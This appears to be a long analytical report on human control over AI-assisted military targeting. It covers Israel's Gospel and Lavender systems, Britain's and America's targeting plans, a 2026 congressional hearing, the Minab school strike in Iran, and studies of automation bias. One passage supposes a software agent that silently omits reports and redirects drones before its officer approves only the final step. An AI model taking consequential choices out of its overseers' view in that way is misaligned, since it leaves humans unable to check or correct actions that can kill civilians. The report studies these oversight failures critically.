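The officer needs to know what evidence raised the score and how often such scores are wrong, but he need not follow the model's mathematics. If the man scored 83 because he shares a phone with his brother, the officer has to see that reason to know to ask which of them made the calls. Just Security, an online forum on law and security policy, adds that operators who cannot see how a system reaches its output may also fail to notice that the output has become unreliable.

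He also needs evidence that the software did not use. Three outputs that agree add little if they all come from the same intercepted calls. Three members of the US House of Representatives introduced a bill in July 2026 that would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). This would catch many errors, but the source also has to be independent, because a human informant may repeat a rumour that has already reached the database.

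The officer needs enough time to look at the evidence and change his mind. A minute may be enough for a video of uniformed soldiers loading a launcher, but it may take hours to work out whether someone belongs to an armed group. He must also be able to refuse without penalty. If an approval takes one click but a rejection requires a written explanation and a call to a superior, he will probably reject fewer targets on a busy night, even though nobody has ordered him to approve them.

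Someone must also be able to stop the attack after the officer approves it. If the aircraft releases its bomb six minutes after approval, and a doubt takes eight minutes to reach anyone with the authority to cancel, that person will hear of it too late to stop the attack.

One person rarely has all five abilities. A bomber pilot usually relies on headquarters to identify the target, yet few people would say air forces lacked control over their bombs before AI. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a study of people working with drone swarms, treats control as a property of the people, institutions and machines together, from design and training to deployment and review. Dividing the work is acceptable if what one person knows reaches the person with the authority to act on it. Control fails if the analyst understands the evidence but only a summary reaches the commander, who alone can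 stop the strike.

Armies already meet some of these conditions. *"New" Challenges for Future C2* (2025), a paper on army command, uses a list of requirements from the scholars Boutin and Woodcock, which includes understanding how a system operates, monitoring its reliability, setting rules for its use and judging whether an attack is legal. The paper concludes that present command practice gives commanders "acceptable, albeit not absolute" control. But the list does not include time or the freedom to refuse, so a staff could meet every requirement while working too fast to reject anything.

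### Reasons and responsibility

Diplomats and campaigners want "meaningful human control", a phrase from the debate about autonomous weapons. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* points out that lawyers still dispute its meaning. The best-known philosophical account, *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018), builds on "guidance control", an idea from the debate about free will. Roughly, people are responsible for an action if it came from their own way of making decisions and that way responds to reasons. For example, a driver who would brake for a child has guidance control of the car even when no child appears.

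Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set two conditions for human control of a system that includes machines. The condition they call tracking requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances. One way to test this is to change a morally important fact and see whether the outcome changes. If the man with the score of 83 turned out to be a doctor who telephones fighters because he treats them, the staff in a system that meets the condition would drop him as a target. If they would have approved him anyway, the system fails the condition, even if an officer signed the approval.

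The other condition, tracing, requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understand what it can do and what is morally at stake in using it. An officer who does not know that one recommendation in ten is wrong lacks part of this understanding. So does an engineer who knows the error rate but does not know that the army uses the system to choose people to bomb.

Philosophers wrote these conditions for machines that act, but *Many roads lead to Rome*, an interview study of physicians, applies them to software that supports medical decisions. Its title quotes the complaint that "the Artificial Intelligence only shows me one road". A doctor shown only one option is in much the same position as Talbert's commander, who is shown one highlighted building.

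Amoroso and colleagues do the same for military software. They start from the ICRC's 2021 position on autonomous weapons, which says people must be able to judge whether a weapon is confined to legitimate targets, and to intervene. They adapt this for software that only advises, so that people must be able to assess whether its inferences are true, form a considered judgement of its recommendations, foresee the effects of acting on them, and filter what it offers.

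In one account, the person who gives approval has three roles: to catch failures, to answer for the result and to act as a moral agent. An officer who approves targets too fast to examine them can still answer for the result, since an inquiry can find his name in the log, but he can hardly catch failures or act as a moral agent. A force that keeps a person in the process mainly for accountability may therefore punish people for mistakes they had no real chance to prevent.

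It is harder to say whose reasons the system should respond to. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) points out that software may follow immediate instructions perfectly and still fail to serve the purpose behind them. For example, a program instructed to list every building a militia's members visit may do so without error, and the list will include the clinic and the bakery.

The paper also discusses the argument that the relevant reasons are those that justify an action, regardless of what motivates the person in charge. On this view, software that faithfully serves a commander who does not care about civilians is not under meaningful human control. This stretches the word "control" too far, because a cruel commander can be in full control of a bombing campaign, and his control is part of what makes him guilty. It is clearer to ask separately whether people controlled the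 attacks and whether the attacks were right.

*Meaningful Human Command* (2026) proposes to replace control with command. It defines control as an operator's direct oversight of a system and power to intervene, and objects that a chain of decisions comes before any deployment. Command describes well how officers use missions, limits and rules to direct people and machines they cannot watch. It helps less with the man who scored 83, because the force must verify that he in particular is a lawful target, whatever general limit a commander has set.

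### Gospel and Lavender in Gaza

Israel's army was using AI to find targets before the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. It set up a targeting division in 2019 to produce targets faster, and its representatives called the May 2021 fighting in Gaza the first AI war. In December 2022 its chief of staff, Aviv Kochavi, said the army was identifying as many targets in a month as it previously had in a year. In February 2023 an officer named as Colonel Yoav, who commanded an AI centre in military intelligence, described a system that finds people from a list of those already "incriminated". He said it did in seconds what used to take hundreds of hours. Nadibaidze and colleagues collected these public statements alongside the later press reports.

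According to those reports, Gospel marks buildings and other structures, while Lavender marks people. Lavender processes surveillance data on Gaza's 2.3 million inhabitants and estimates, on a scale from 1 to 100, how likely each is to be active in the military wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It learned the characteristics of known members and looks for similar ones in everyone else. "Where's Daddy?", the program that alerts operators when a marked person is at home, appears to rely on mobile phone locations.

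The most serious allegations come from anonymous Israeli sources who spoke to +972 and Local Call. They said that before the war, staff checked that a proposed human target was a senior operative, confirmed his address and worked out when he was at home. In the first two weeks of the war, intelligence personnel checked samples of Lavender's list in this way. They stopped when a sample showed that about 90 per cent of the names were right, and then treated the list as if it were an order. One of these sources gave the account of 20-second approvals. Sources also told +972 that the army had decided in advance that an attack could kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for a junior fighter and, in several cases, more than 100 for a senior commander.

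Checking a sample is a reasonable way to estimate how often a program is wrong, but it cannot show which of the remaining names are mistakes. *The Guardian* reported that the system had identified 37,000 people. If the sample's error rate held for all of them, about 3,700 were listed by mistake. The rate may not have held, because a figure measured at one score threshold no longer applies if commanders later lower the threshold to get more names. Reviewing the whole list at 20 seconds per name would have taken one person 206 hours, while spending an hour on each name would have taken 50 analysts about three months of eight-hour shifts.

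The Israeli army rejected this account. In a June 2024 statement, it called Gospel and Lavender "merely tools" that help analysts cross-reference existing intelligence, and said human analysts always identify targets. It says intelligence researchers receive Gospel's suggestions, and operational and legal teams then examine them.

The two accounts overlap more than they seem to. An analyst who finds a name in Lavender, confirms that the person is male and approves him has formally identified a target. In *Opinio Juris*, Christopher Elliott suggested that Lavender was meant as a store of intelligence for looking up people of interest, but that the army may in practice have used it for validation. An analyst who already suspects someone might take the person's presence in Lavender as confirmation, even if the suspicion and the score come from the same phone records.

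Michael Schmitt, an American scholar of the law of war, discussed both systems on Articles of War ten days after the army's statement. Nadibaidze and colleagues cite his post for the view that Gospel suggests buildings that might be military objectives. On that description, using the software is not unlawful in itself, and the legal question is what people do to verify a suggestion before they attack. Amoroso and colleagues conclude more harshly that the reported practice is enough to show a failure to take precautions. The two positions are compatible because the first is about what the software does, not how reviewers reportedly used it.

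Later reporting has supported some of the allegations better than others. In December 2024 *The New York Times*, after reviewing military records and interviewing soldiers and officials, reported that an order of 7 October 2023 let officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in a strike. The army told the newspaper that its rules had changed after that day but that it still followed the law. Kahn and colleagues, however, doubt the early reports that decisions took seconds.

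| Claim | Who makes it | How well supported |
|---|---|---|
| The army used AI tools to help identify targets | Army officials, in public | Established |
| The army attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days | The army's own figures | Established as the army's count |
| People approved the targets | The army and its anonymous critics | Agreed, but they dispute how much checking people did |
| Approvals took about 20 seconds | One anonymous source | Disputed |
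| About 10 per cent of Lavender's names were wrong | Anonymous sources | Unconfirmed, with no published sample |
| Commanders set limits on civilian deaths in advance | Anonymous sources, then *The New York Times* | Better supported, though the army has not confirmed the numbers given to +972 |

If the anonymous accounts are accurate, the reviewers lacked time, independent evidence and the freedom to refuse. But the same accounts suggest that commanders knew the error rate, set the limits and chose to go ahead. On that evidence, the commanders still controlled the campaign, even if the reviewers had little left to decide. That makes the commanders easier to hold responsible, because nobody can blame the program for a risk that its users measured and accepted.

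Early in the war, an Israeli colonel told *The Jerusalem Post* that AI had helped the army assemble new targets faster than it could attack them. His remark also weakens the excuse that reviewers had no time, because a force with more targets than it can bomb can drop the doubtful ones without slowing its attacks. However, he was speaking of targets in general, so the surplus may not have included the individuals whom Lavender marked.

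### From recommending to acting

A software agent is a program that receives a goal, plans the steps towards it and carries them out, often by operating other programs. Maven users can already work with AI assistants through Maven Agent Studio, and they could give agents longer tasks. Suppose an officer tells an agent to confirm a suspected launcher by six o'clock. The agent searches the reports, leaves out those it rates as irrelevant, sends a drone for another look, drafts the target file and reserves an aircraft. None of these steps is an attack, but one of the omitted reports may have identified the vehicle as a farmer's truck, and the drone may have stopped watching a road where civilians were gathering. The officer approves only the last step, and no person made the choices that led to it.

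*The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026) describes this as a shift of initiative and interpretation to the software, which takes over deciding what to look into and what the findings mean. Those decisions used to be much of an analyst's job. The paper argues that targeting requires a minimum of human agency, whether this is called human control or human judgement. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* argues that in military intelligence, people should keep judging why the force collects information, which categories make something a target, how uncertain the evidence is, who receives it, and what follows from a machine's classification.

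Agents make both of the philosophers' conditions harder to meet, according to *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*. The officer gives one instruction, but the agent may take hundreds of steps, any of which could follow the instruction yet defeat its purpose. Responsibility is also harder to trace if the officer does not know which steps the agent took. However, an agent can record every search it made and every report it left out, whereas an analyst seldom writes down what he skimmed. A log of 4,000 entries is useful to an investigator months later, but it helps the officer before the attack only if he can find the three or four that matter.

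Some military software may already act without waiting for approval. Russia's Bylina system detects radars and radio signals and works out how to jam them. Nadibaidze and colleagues relay reports that it can do so without necessarily involving an operator. Jamming usually does less permanent harm than a bomb, though it might cut off an ambulance's radio. Nadibaidze and colleagues also cite a 2019 article from a Chinese military newspaper about systems that would "autonomously carry out the cycle of reconnaissance, identification, strike, and evaluation". The article describes an ambition, and there is little public information about what China has built.

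Britain is planning a Digital Targeting Web to help its forces quickly find, decide on and attack targets. RUSI's *The UK's Digital Targeting Web*, published on 3 November 2026, explains that it would connect sensors, decision-makers and weapons across land, sea and air, and that its success depends partly on trust. The Royal Navy demonstrated part of the idea in 2022 with Project StormCloud, whose software identified objects on the ground and suggested which weapon to use against each target. Faster connections need not weaken human control. They could give an officer a recent image that he would otherwise never have seen, but they could also send him so many targets that he has no time to look at it.

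Ten days after RUSI's paper, *Autonomous military targeting* (Overton, 2026) raised concerns about human control in Britain's plans and criticised the Ministry of Defence for failing to record civilian harm. This failure weakens control because a force that does not find out whom its attacks killed cannot learn how often its officers approved the wrong target, or whether the new software has made such mistakes more or less common.

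CNAS (2026), a defence think tank in Washington, wants the United States to adopt military AI faster and keep it under human control. It also predicts that as people hand over more tasks, from analysing intelligence to choosing targets, they will be unable to supervise everything the AI does. If so, a force could still require human approval for each strike but lose control of most of the work behind it. The limits people set beforehand would then matter more, such as what an AI agent may do without approval and which kinds of target it may never propose.

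### The hearing in Washington

On 16 September 2026 members of Congress heard similar arguments from five witnesses. The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), the official notice of the hearing, names speakers from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, an institute for AI governance and a university ethics centre. It lists nobody from the Pentagon or a company that builds targeting software.

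In *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026), Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, said that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control." She said that AI had cut some decisions in Ukraine from hours to minutes. She doubted that someone supervising several systems at once could recognise a wrong recommendation and step in before it did harm. In many cases, she argued, the person who makes the final decision lacks the information, the time or the ability to challenge the system.

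Pentagon policy requires that people exercise appropriate judgement over force used by autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, but the witnesses were also concerned about software that only gives advice. Similarly, Small Wars Journal's *Human Judgment at Machine Speed* (2026) praised the House bill of July 2026 for raising the right question but warned that the answer "cannot be reduced to who clicks last".

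Joseph Chapa, a former military officer who studies military ethics, told the commission to consider not only how autonomous a system is but also whether it relies on statistical inference, what happens when it fails in a particular environment, and whether anyone can audit its decisions afterwards. He said statistical systems can produce very different outputs from slightly different inputs. An officer who sees one recommendation may therefore not know that a photograph taken a minute later would have led to the opposite one.

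The witnesses identified ways approval can become empty, but the published account of their testimony includes no measurement of how often this happens. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA warned that when AI shortens the steps before a strike, it becomes hard to determine afterwards whether anyone exercised real judgement, which is one reason such measurement is difficult. A log showing that an officer had a file open for 20 seconds would be good evidence of haste, but if it showed ten minutes, an investigator would still have to find out whether the officer had spent that time checking the target.

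## The strike on the school in Minab, 28 February 2026

The deadliest reported strike of the war with Iran hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, on the first morning of the war. People on every side of the dispute about targeting software cite it. Most of what happened at the school is known from witnesses, videos and satellite images. Far less is known about how the building ended up on an American target list, because the Pentagon has not published its inquiry.

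### The building and its record

The school stood beside a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces, in a building that had once been part of the base. Journalists at The Washington Post and outside experts used satellite images to trace the building's separation from the base, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) published their findings. The school gained separate entrances between mid-2015 and early 2016, and an outdoor play area appears on Google Earth as early as 2017. In 2022, new walls separated a medical clinic from the buildings around it.

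The US Defense Intelligence Agency still classified the school building as military, according to a legal analysis on Just Security. The analysis accepts that the naval base was a lawful target but holds that the school was not, because it had become civilian and was separate from the base, and the misclassification could not change that. Amnesty International cites a New York Times report that the US military's preliminary investigation blamed outdated data.

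The entry therefore stayed wrong for about ten years after the change. For most of that time there was no urgency to strike Minab, so the pace of the 2026 campaign cannot explain why the record went uncorrected for so long. Noticing the play area would not have been enough to protect the school, either. If a force keeps its images in one program and its target files in another, someone still has to use the analyst's note about a playground to correct the target file.

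### Who was left to check

The Pentagon's 2022 plan to reduce civilian harm, which Hegseth later abandoned, had created posts for people to look for sites like the school in Minab. According to NPR's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026), they helped to draw up no-strike lists of schools and of religious and cultural sites, told planners where civilians were concentrated, and suggested smaller or more precise weapons. Some worked at a new Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. ProPublica interviewed one of them, a former special operations targeting specialist named Bryant, who had been a senior adviser to the programme just over a year before the strike. He had believed the military was finally getting serious about reform.

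A US official told NPR that by the time of the war, Central Command had one staff member assigned to reducing civilian casualties. The official added that commands were paying from their own budgets for analysts to do work that the Pentagon had once planned centrally. Some checking may therefore have continued under other job titles, so the figure of one person may overstate the loss.

One person working eight hours a day through the 30-day build-up would have had 240 hours, or about 14 minutes for each of the roughly 1,000 first-day targets. A team of ten would have had nearly two and a half hours for each. One person with many other duties could not have investigated the whole list, but seeing a playground in a recent image takes less than 14 minutes. The cuts made it less likely that anyone would look, but the mistake was still avoidable because the staff who planned the attack had the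 same images available and their own duty to verify the target.

### The morning of the strike

28 February was a Saturday, a school day in Iran. After the staff heard that war had begun, they announced that the school was closing and telephoned the parents. Airwars (2026) has compiled dozens of accounts from families, survivors and the Iranian press. Many parents said half an hour or less passed between the first notice and the attack. Fooziyeh Zakeri, a teacher who was in the yard with her preschool class, said the first missile hit at about 11.16 and the second less than a minute later.

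The most detailed outside investigation comes from the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran, a panel of three experts that the UN Human Rights Council set up in 2022. YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026), published on a campaigning site, quotes the mission's report and gives its main physical findings. The missiles struck between 10.30 and 11.30. Investigators counted seven detonation points across the school and the base, with direct hits on the centre of the school. The mission found that two missiles hit the school, though some early reports had said three. The first hit the ground floor, and the second hit the floor above after children had gone up there. A Red Crescent doctor recalled that staff had taken a group of pupils to the prayer room for safety and that the second explosion hit that area.

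Weapons specialists identified the missile as a Tomahawk, a precision-guided cruise missile that only US forces used in this war. Amnesty International notes that the attack hit the school individually, along with 12 other structures in the IRGC compound. The mission concluded that the school building was "the intended point of impact" and that the damage did not come from a stray missile. Two hits on the middle of a building suggest that the missiles worked as intended and that someone was wrong about what the building was. If Zakeri's timing is right, nobody could have called off the second missile after seeing the first explosion.

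The base was a lawful target, but the school next to it had 264 pupils, according to Iran's education ministry. If the target file had correctly shown the school, the planners would have had to consider the danger to the children from strikes on the base, and whether to hit the nearest buildings at night or use smaller weapons there. The surprise daylight opening was a reason to attack in the morning, but they would have had to weigh it against the school being full at that time.

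### Why the death tolls differ

| Date | Source | Count |
|---|---|---|
| 28 February | Iranian state broadcaster | 40 dead |
| 28 February | Governor of Minab | 51 students dead |
| 1 March | Iranian education ministry | 149 students dead |
| Later reports | Iranian state media | 168 dead |
| 9 April | Prosecutor of Minab | 156 dead, including 120 students |
| September | UN mission | At least 156 dead |
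| October update | Airwars | At least 157 dead, including 123 children |

The first death tolls rose because rescuers were still digging. Some covered only students, while others included everyone killed. The toll later fell from 168 to 156 after an official investigation in which many families needed DNA tests to identify their relatives. An Iranian parliamentary health spokesman said that about 40 per cent of the bodies could not at first be identified, so the early lists may have included a few victims twice. Makan Nasiri, aged seven, was still missing in April even after the DNA tests.

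The prosecutor's total consists of 120 students, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician from the clinic and a six-month-old fetus. The UN figure appears to follow his. *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, an Associated Press report in Gulf News, gives a total of at least 178 civilian deaths in the two US strikes that the mission examined. The other strike accounts for 22 of these deaths, which leaves 156 in Minab.

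Airwars does not accept a government's list until independent sources confirm each name. It had earlier confirmed 152 deaths, including 117 children, and those numbers still circulate. It has since identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children, all 13 or younger. Boys had classrooms on the ground floor of Shajareh Tayyebeh, which many reports call a girls' school, and the prosecutor counted 73 boys and 47 girls among the dead.

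### What Washington has said

The Associated Press found that the US military had evidence almost immediately that the site had been hit (*As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike that killed*, The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). According to Erfan, President Trump nevertheless publicly blamed Iran. On 10 March Hegseth alleged that Iran was using schools to launch attacks. The UN mission found no evidence that anyone was using this school for military purposes.

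A day after Hegseth's remarks, The New York Times (2026) reported that the military's preliminary inquiry had found the United States responsible. The Pentagon then raised the inquiry to a higher level, and investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike. On 19 May, Admiral Cooper told Congress that the investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). He came closest to an admission when he said that the attack "correlated" with US strikes on the IRGC base. In June, Trump cited the investigation and said that "nobody" had attacked a girls' school on purpose.

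Trump was relying on findings that the public could not read. On 13 July, members of Congress called on the Pentagon to release them, according to *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026). The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relays a CNN report that the military had also delayed a review of the intelligence connected with the strike. By mid-September the Pentagon had still not published any findings, even preliminary ones.

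Secrecy has some justification, because a full report might reveal how the United States collects intelligence. But without naming a source or describing a satellite, the Pentagon could publish the age of the target entry, the date of the last image anyone examined and the number of people who reviewed the file. Those details would answer most of the questions about human judgement in this case.

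### What part the software played

The officials who spoke to The New York Times in March thought new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. They attributed it to a common kind of human error in war. They also said that Claude worked with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers.

Their judgement deserves some weight, since they knew of the inquiry's early results and the wrong classification could have been made without a machine. But they gave it anonymously, less than two weeks after the strike, while the military was defending its use of the same tools in a continuing war. They also treated human error and technology as alternatives, although a program can contribute to human error. An analyst may accept an old entry because the program presents it neatly beside current data.

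The September account is less favourable to the software. Officials involved in the unpublished review told Bloomberg that overreliance on AI had contributed to the strike. According to Erfan's summary of the Bloomberg investigation, the military relied on an AI targeting system for work that used to take human analysts hours. The Pentagon has not publicly blamed anything for the strike, and the officials named AI as one of four factors, so Erfan's headline that the Pentagon blames AI goes further than the evidence.

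"Overreliance" could describe several different failures, and they would call for different remedies.

- Staff may have assumed that the platform would warn them about an old record. If it had no such function, they were trusting a safeguard that did not exist.

- The software may have put the building forward as a target, and reviewers may have treated its appearance on the screen as a sign that somebody had already checked it. This would be automation bias in the usual sense.

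- The software may only have sped up the work around the entry, such as choosing a missile and assigning a ship. Staff could then have moved so many files through the system that nobody spent long on this one.

- Commanders may have thought that the software made human specialists less necessary, and accepted the cuts to civilian-harm staff for that reason.

The published accounts do not establish which of these happened. The first would be easy to check from the platform's documentation and the reviewers' training. Checking the second would require the history of the target file, including when the building first appeared and what the reviewers saw. In either case, the supplier could fairly say that the military is responsible for the accuracy of its own data, but the supplier may still have designed a screen on which an entry ten years out of date looked the same as one from last week.

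An old entry may not fully explain the strike. According to AsiaOne's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026), a Reuters report, the mission found that the United States had relied on inadequately verified intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. The two explanations could both be true if an old file described the building as part of the base and a new report placed a commander somewhere in the compound. A recent image could have corrected the first mistake, but the second required someone to ask how reliable the report was and which building it referred to.

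A commander's visit would also have put some time pressure on the planners, because he might leave. This is the best available argument that speed was necessary in Minab. It does not excuse a failure to identify the building, because staff could have identified it weeks earlier, before they knew whether anyone important would be there.

### The war-crime finding

The mission published its report, A/HRC/63/61, on 17 September. It found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack that killed or injured civilians or damaged civilian objects. Fact-finding bodies usually apply this "reasonable grounds" standard, which is much lower than the proof beyond reasonable doubt required for a criminal conviction. The report does not bind any state, though prosecutors may use its evidence.

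The mission's chair, Sara Hossain, described its sources to the Human Rights Council (UN Geneva, *HRC 63- Human Rights in Iran*, 2026). Her team interviewed 73 witnesses for the whole report, which also covers Iran's violent suppression of protests, and studied satellite images, videos and photographs. Iran sent the investigators 75 documents but did not let them into the country. They also wrote to Washington three times and received no reply, according to Shalev's *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (2026). The mission therefore had good physical evidence from the school but much weaker access to the people who planned the attack.

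The mission's legal conclusion depends on what those people knew. It found that failing to update the intelligence and confirm the target was worse than negligence because, in its view, the United States directed the strikes at the school "while being aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object". Knowingly taking such a risk without good reason is recklessness, while negligence is failing to notice a risk that one should have noticed.

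The mission also examined a strike in Lamerd, where missiles that scatter tungsten pellets killed 22 civilians at a sports complex and nearby homes. Central Command has denied striking that city on 28 February. Unlike in Minab, the alleged fault in Lamerd was the choice of a weapon that spreads fragments over a wide area.

Lawyers who take the deaths seriously have criticised the UN fact-finding mission's reasoning. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, finds the mission's case against the Iranian government convincing, but thinks it could have said more to make its case against the United States convincing too. This criticism does not mean that the mission's conclusion is wrong. Opinio Juris' *The Iran IIFFM’s Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (2026) praises the report's painstaking catalogue of Iran's abuses but rejects its analysis of war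 crimes.

A fuller argument would help the mission's case that the strike was indiscriminate. Under Additional Protocol I, one kind of indiscriminate attack is an attack that is not directed at a specific military objective. The mission found that US forces aimed at this particular building. Read literally, the definition still fits, because a school is not a military objective. But if the planners sincerely believed that the building was a barracks or an office, they aimed at what they took to be a specific military objective, and many lawyers would call that a mistake of identity. The mission would have to answer that an attacker who does not bother to find out what a building is has not really distinguished between soldiers and civilians. That argument is reasonable, but it needs evidence of how little the attacker did to check.

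The other gap is that the mission attributes awareness of the risk to "the US", but a criminal court tries individuals. One official may have known that many entries in the database were old, while another approved this strike without knowing that. Combining what one knew with what the other did would not give either of them a guilty mind. A prosecutor would need evidence that a particular person knew enough to suspect the entry and let the attack go ahead anyway. The Pentagon's interviews could supply that evidence or show that no such person existed.

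A trial is also unlikely for practical reasons. Neither the United States nor Iran has joined the International Criminal Court, and the court's statute does not list launching an indiscriminate attack as a separate crime. Iran could accept the court's authority through a declaration, but prosecutors could then investigate Iranian officials as well. US military courts could try American personnel if the government chose to bring a case.

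The argument that the United States broke its duty to take precautions is stronger, because it does not require proof of a guilty mind. The building was a fixed target, its use had changed years earlier, commercial images showed the change, and US forces had weeks to prepare. Sarah Yager, the Washington director of Human Rights Watch (2026), said on the basis of the leaked findings that the strike "cannot be boiled down to a blameless mistake". Lawfare, a legal website, explains that a mistake does not excuse a failure to take necessary measures, such as keeping no-strike lists up to date. The United States could rebut this argument by showing that staff checked but were misled, but it has offered no such evidence in public.

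In response to the UN report, a White House spokesperson said the Human Rights Council had spent decades "spouting unserious nonsense" and that only Iran had committed war crimes in this conflict. The State Department said that the United States had left the Council and gave no credibility to the findings. Neither statement, as the Associated Press reported it, disputed that an American missile hit the school. The legal debate has continued without an official account of the strike. On 18 November, *The United States’ Missile Strike on Minab Elementary School Part II* (Amann and Dannenbaum, 2026) considered how the United States might answer for the strike under the law of war.

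### What each side can take from the case

Those who blame institutions have the best evidence. A wrong record, an agency that did not correct it and too few people to question it would be enough to explain the strike even without AI, much as similar failures explained the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. But the case does not show that the software played no part. The officials closest to the inquiry reportedly listed overreliance on AI among the causes, and institutions also made the decision to let a program replace hours of human work.

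The Minab strike gives critics of fast targeting a serious reason to worry about how targets are reviewed. Either people checked the file and failed to identify a building that a current image would have shown to be a school, or nobody checked it and the formal approval meant very little. The strike is weaker evidence that operators defer to machines, because the public does not know what the software recommended or how any reviewer responded. A slower campaign would have helped only if someone had used the extra hours to look at the school, since the error had already gone uncorrected for years when there was plenty of time.

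Supporters of machine help can point out that software is good at tedious work such as comparing an old target list with new images. A program that flagged every building with a new playground or wall could have brought this entry to an analyst's attention long before the war. But the United States already had an advanced targeting platform in February 2026, and it did not prevent the strike. Supporters who cite Minab as an argument for more AI would have to explain why the tools in use gave no warning or, if they gave one, why people ignored it.

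One disaster also cannot show how accurate the whole campaign was. Nobody outside the military knows whether the school was the only wrongly identified target among the 1,000 or so that US forces struck on the first day. If it was, the error rate was 0.1 per cent, which might be lower than in earlier wars. But other errors may have gone uncounted, because a strike that destroys an empty clinic or kills a family on a remote farm attracts less attention from journalists, investigators and satellite analysts than one that kills 123 children.

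## Safeguards for fast review and the evidence for them

The proposed safeguards address different failures, and some take seconds while others take days. A recent image might have shown planners that the building in Minab was a school. An image would do little to help an analyst who believes a wrong score based on a man's phone contacts, and nothing to help a reviewer whose superior dislikes rejections.

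Most of the evidence for these safeguards comes from civilian work. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviewed 35 experimental studies with 19,774 participants. Eleven of the studies were in health care and only a handful in defence. Nearly half of the participants came from Horowitz and Kahn's aircraft-identification task. A radiologist reading a scan does similar work to an analyst reading a satellite image, but none of the participants in these studies was approving an attack.

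### What the reviewer sees

The simplest proposal is to display the age and source of each record, which is meant to keep an old entry from looking as reliable as a new one. Reading a date takes a second or two, but filling in dates missing from a database may first take months.

The evidence for this is indirect. In an experiment by Kupfer and colleagues (2023), 93 people chose job candidates with the help of an AI dashboard. Those who saw a single matching score checked less than those who saw separate scores for education, skills and personality, but their decisions were no worse. Showing the components of a recommendation may therefore encourage checking without improving decisions. Staff will also soon click past warnings that are too common, for example if 600 of 1,000 entries carry an age warning. A stronger safeguard would block approval of a fixed target until someone had opened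 an image taken after a set date.

Many developers also want the software to explain its recommendations. Romeo and Conti conclude that explanations often make users more willing to accept a system without making their decisions more accurate, and can increase trust in wrong advice. One reason is that an explanation directs users' attention. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues gave 92 radiologists heat maps, which colour the parts of a scan that most influenced the model. The maps improved accuracy when the AI was right, but when it was wrong they made radiologists more likely to diagnose disease that was not there, probably because they concentrated on the coloured areas and neglected the rest.

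Vered and colleagues argue that people may also take the mere presence of an explanation as a sign that the system is trustworthy. Making explanations longer or shorter does not solve the problem. Cecil and colleagues found that complex explanations overloaded people. In a study of 220 psychiatrists, Jacobs and colleagues found that very simple explanations were the most misleading when the AI was wrong.

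Vasconcelos and colleagues found more hopeful evidence in an experiment in which 731 people solved mazes: explanations can reduce over-reliance if the task is hard and the explanation is easy to use. This suggests judging targeting software by whether its explanations give the reviewer something to check. An officer who learns that the score of 83 is based on a shared phone can ask who made the calls. If the screen shows only that the man "matches the profile of known members", the officer has nothing to investigate but may feel better informed.

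Another proposal is to ask for the operator's judgement before showing the machine's, to reduce anchoring on the machine's suggestion. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested this with 199 people who were choosing substitutes for ingredients in meals. Some had to answer before they saw the AI's advice, some had to wait for it, and some had to request it. These designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did, and participants did about as well with either when the advice was right. But participants preferred and trusted the explanations more. A force that chose its software by user preference might therefore buy the version that leads operators to accept more wrong advice.

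Having people answer before they see the AI's answer has drawbacks too. Cabitza and colleagues compared this order with the reverse in 12 radiologists and 44 cardiologists. Seeing the AI's answer first improved accuracy overall, but it also made doctors more likely to follow the AI when it was wrong. Doctors who answered first tended to stick to their own view if the AI disagreed, and to trust the AI too much afterwards if it agreed. So the better order depends on how much worse a wrongful attack is than a missed target.

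Forming a view of 1,000 files at two minutes each takes about 33 hours of work, which ten analysts could finish in under half a shift. But each analyst knows that the software put the file in the queue, which is a hint. A staff could weaken the hint by mixing in images that the software had not flagged. This would also check for objects the software had missed, which people found harder to notice than false alarms in experiments by Matzen and colleagues.

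Requiring a second source can catch errors that the reviewer shares with the machine. The check takes minutes if a recent image is already on file, and hours or a day if a drone or satellite has to take one. The case for it is mainly logical, since extra reviewers cannot catch a mistake in a database they all consult. Kupfer and colleagues also found that people who checked the AI's recommendations more thoroughly made more accurate decisions, although careful people might have decided better anyway.

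### Who does the reviewing

Training before an operation takes no time from the operation itself. The best evidence favours training in the task. Kücking and colleagues asked 210 nurses and physicians to assess wounds with AI advice, and those trained in wound care were less likely to accept false recommendations. This fits the West Point experiment, in which cadets identified aircraft better than civilians did and were less easily misled. The evidence for teaching people about AI in general is weaker, because Romeo and Conti rely partly on Horowitz and Kahn's curve, whose upper end is based on very few people.

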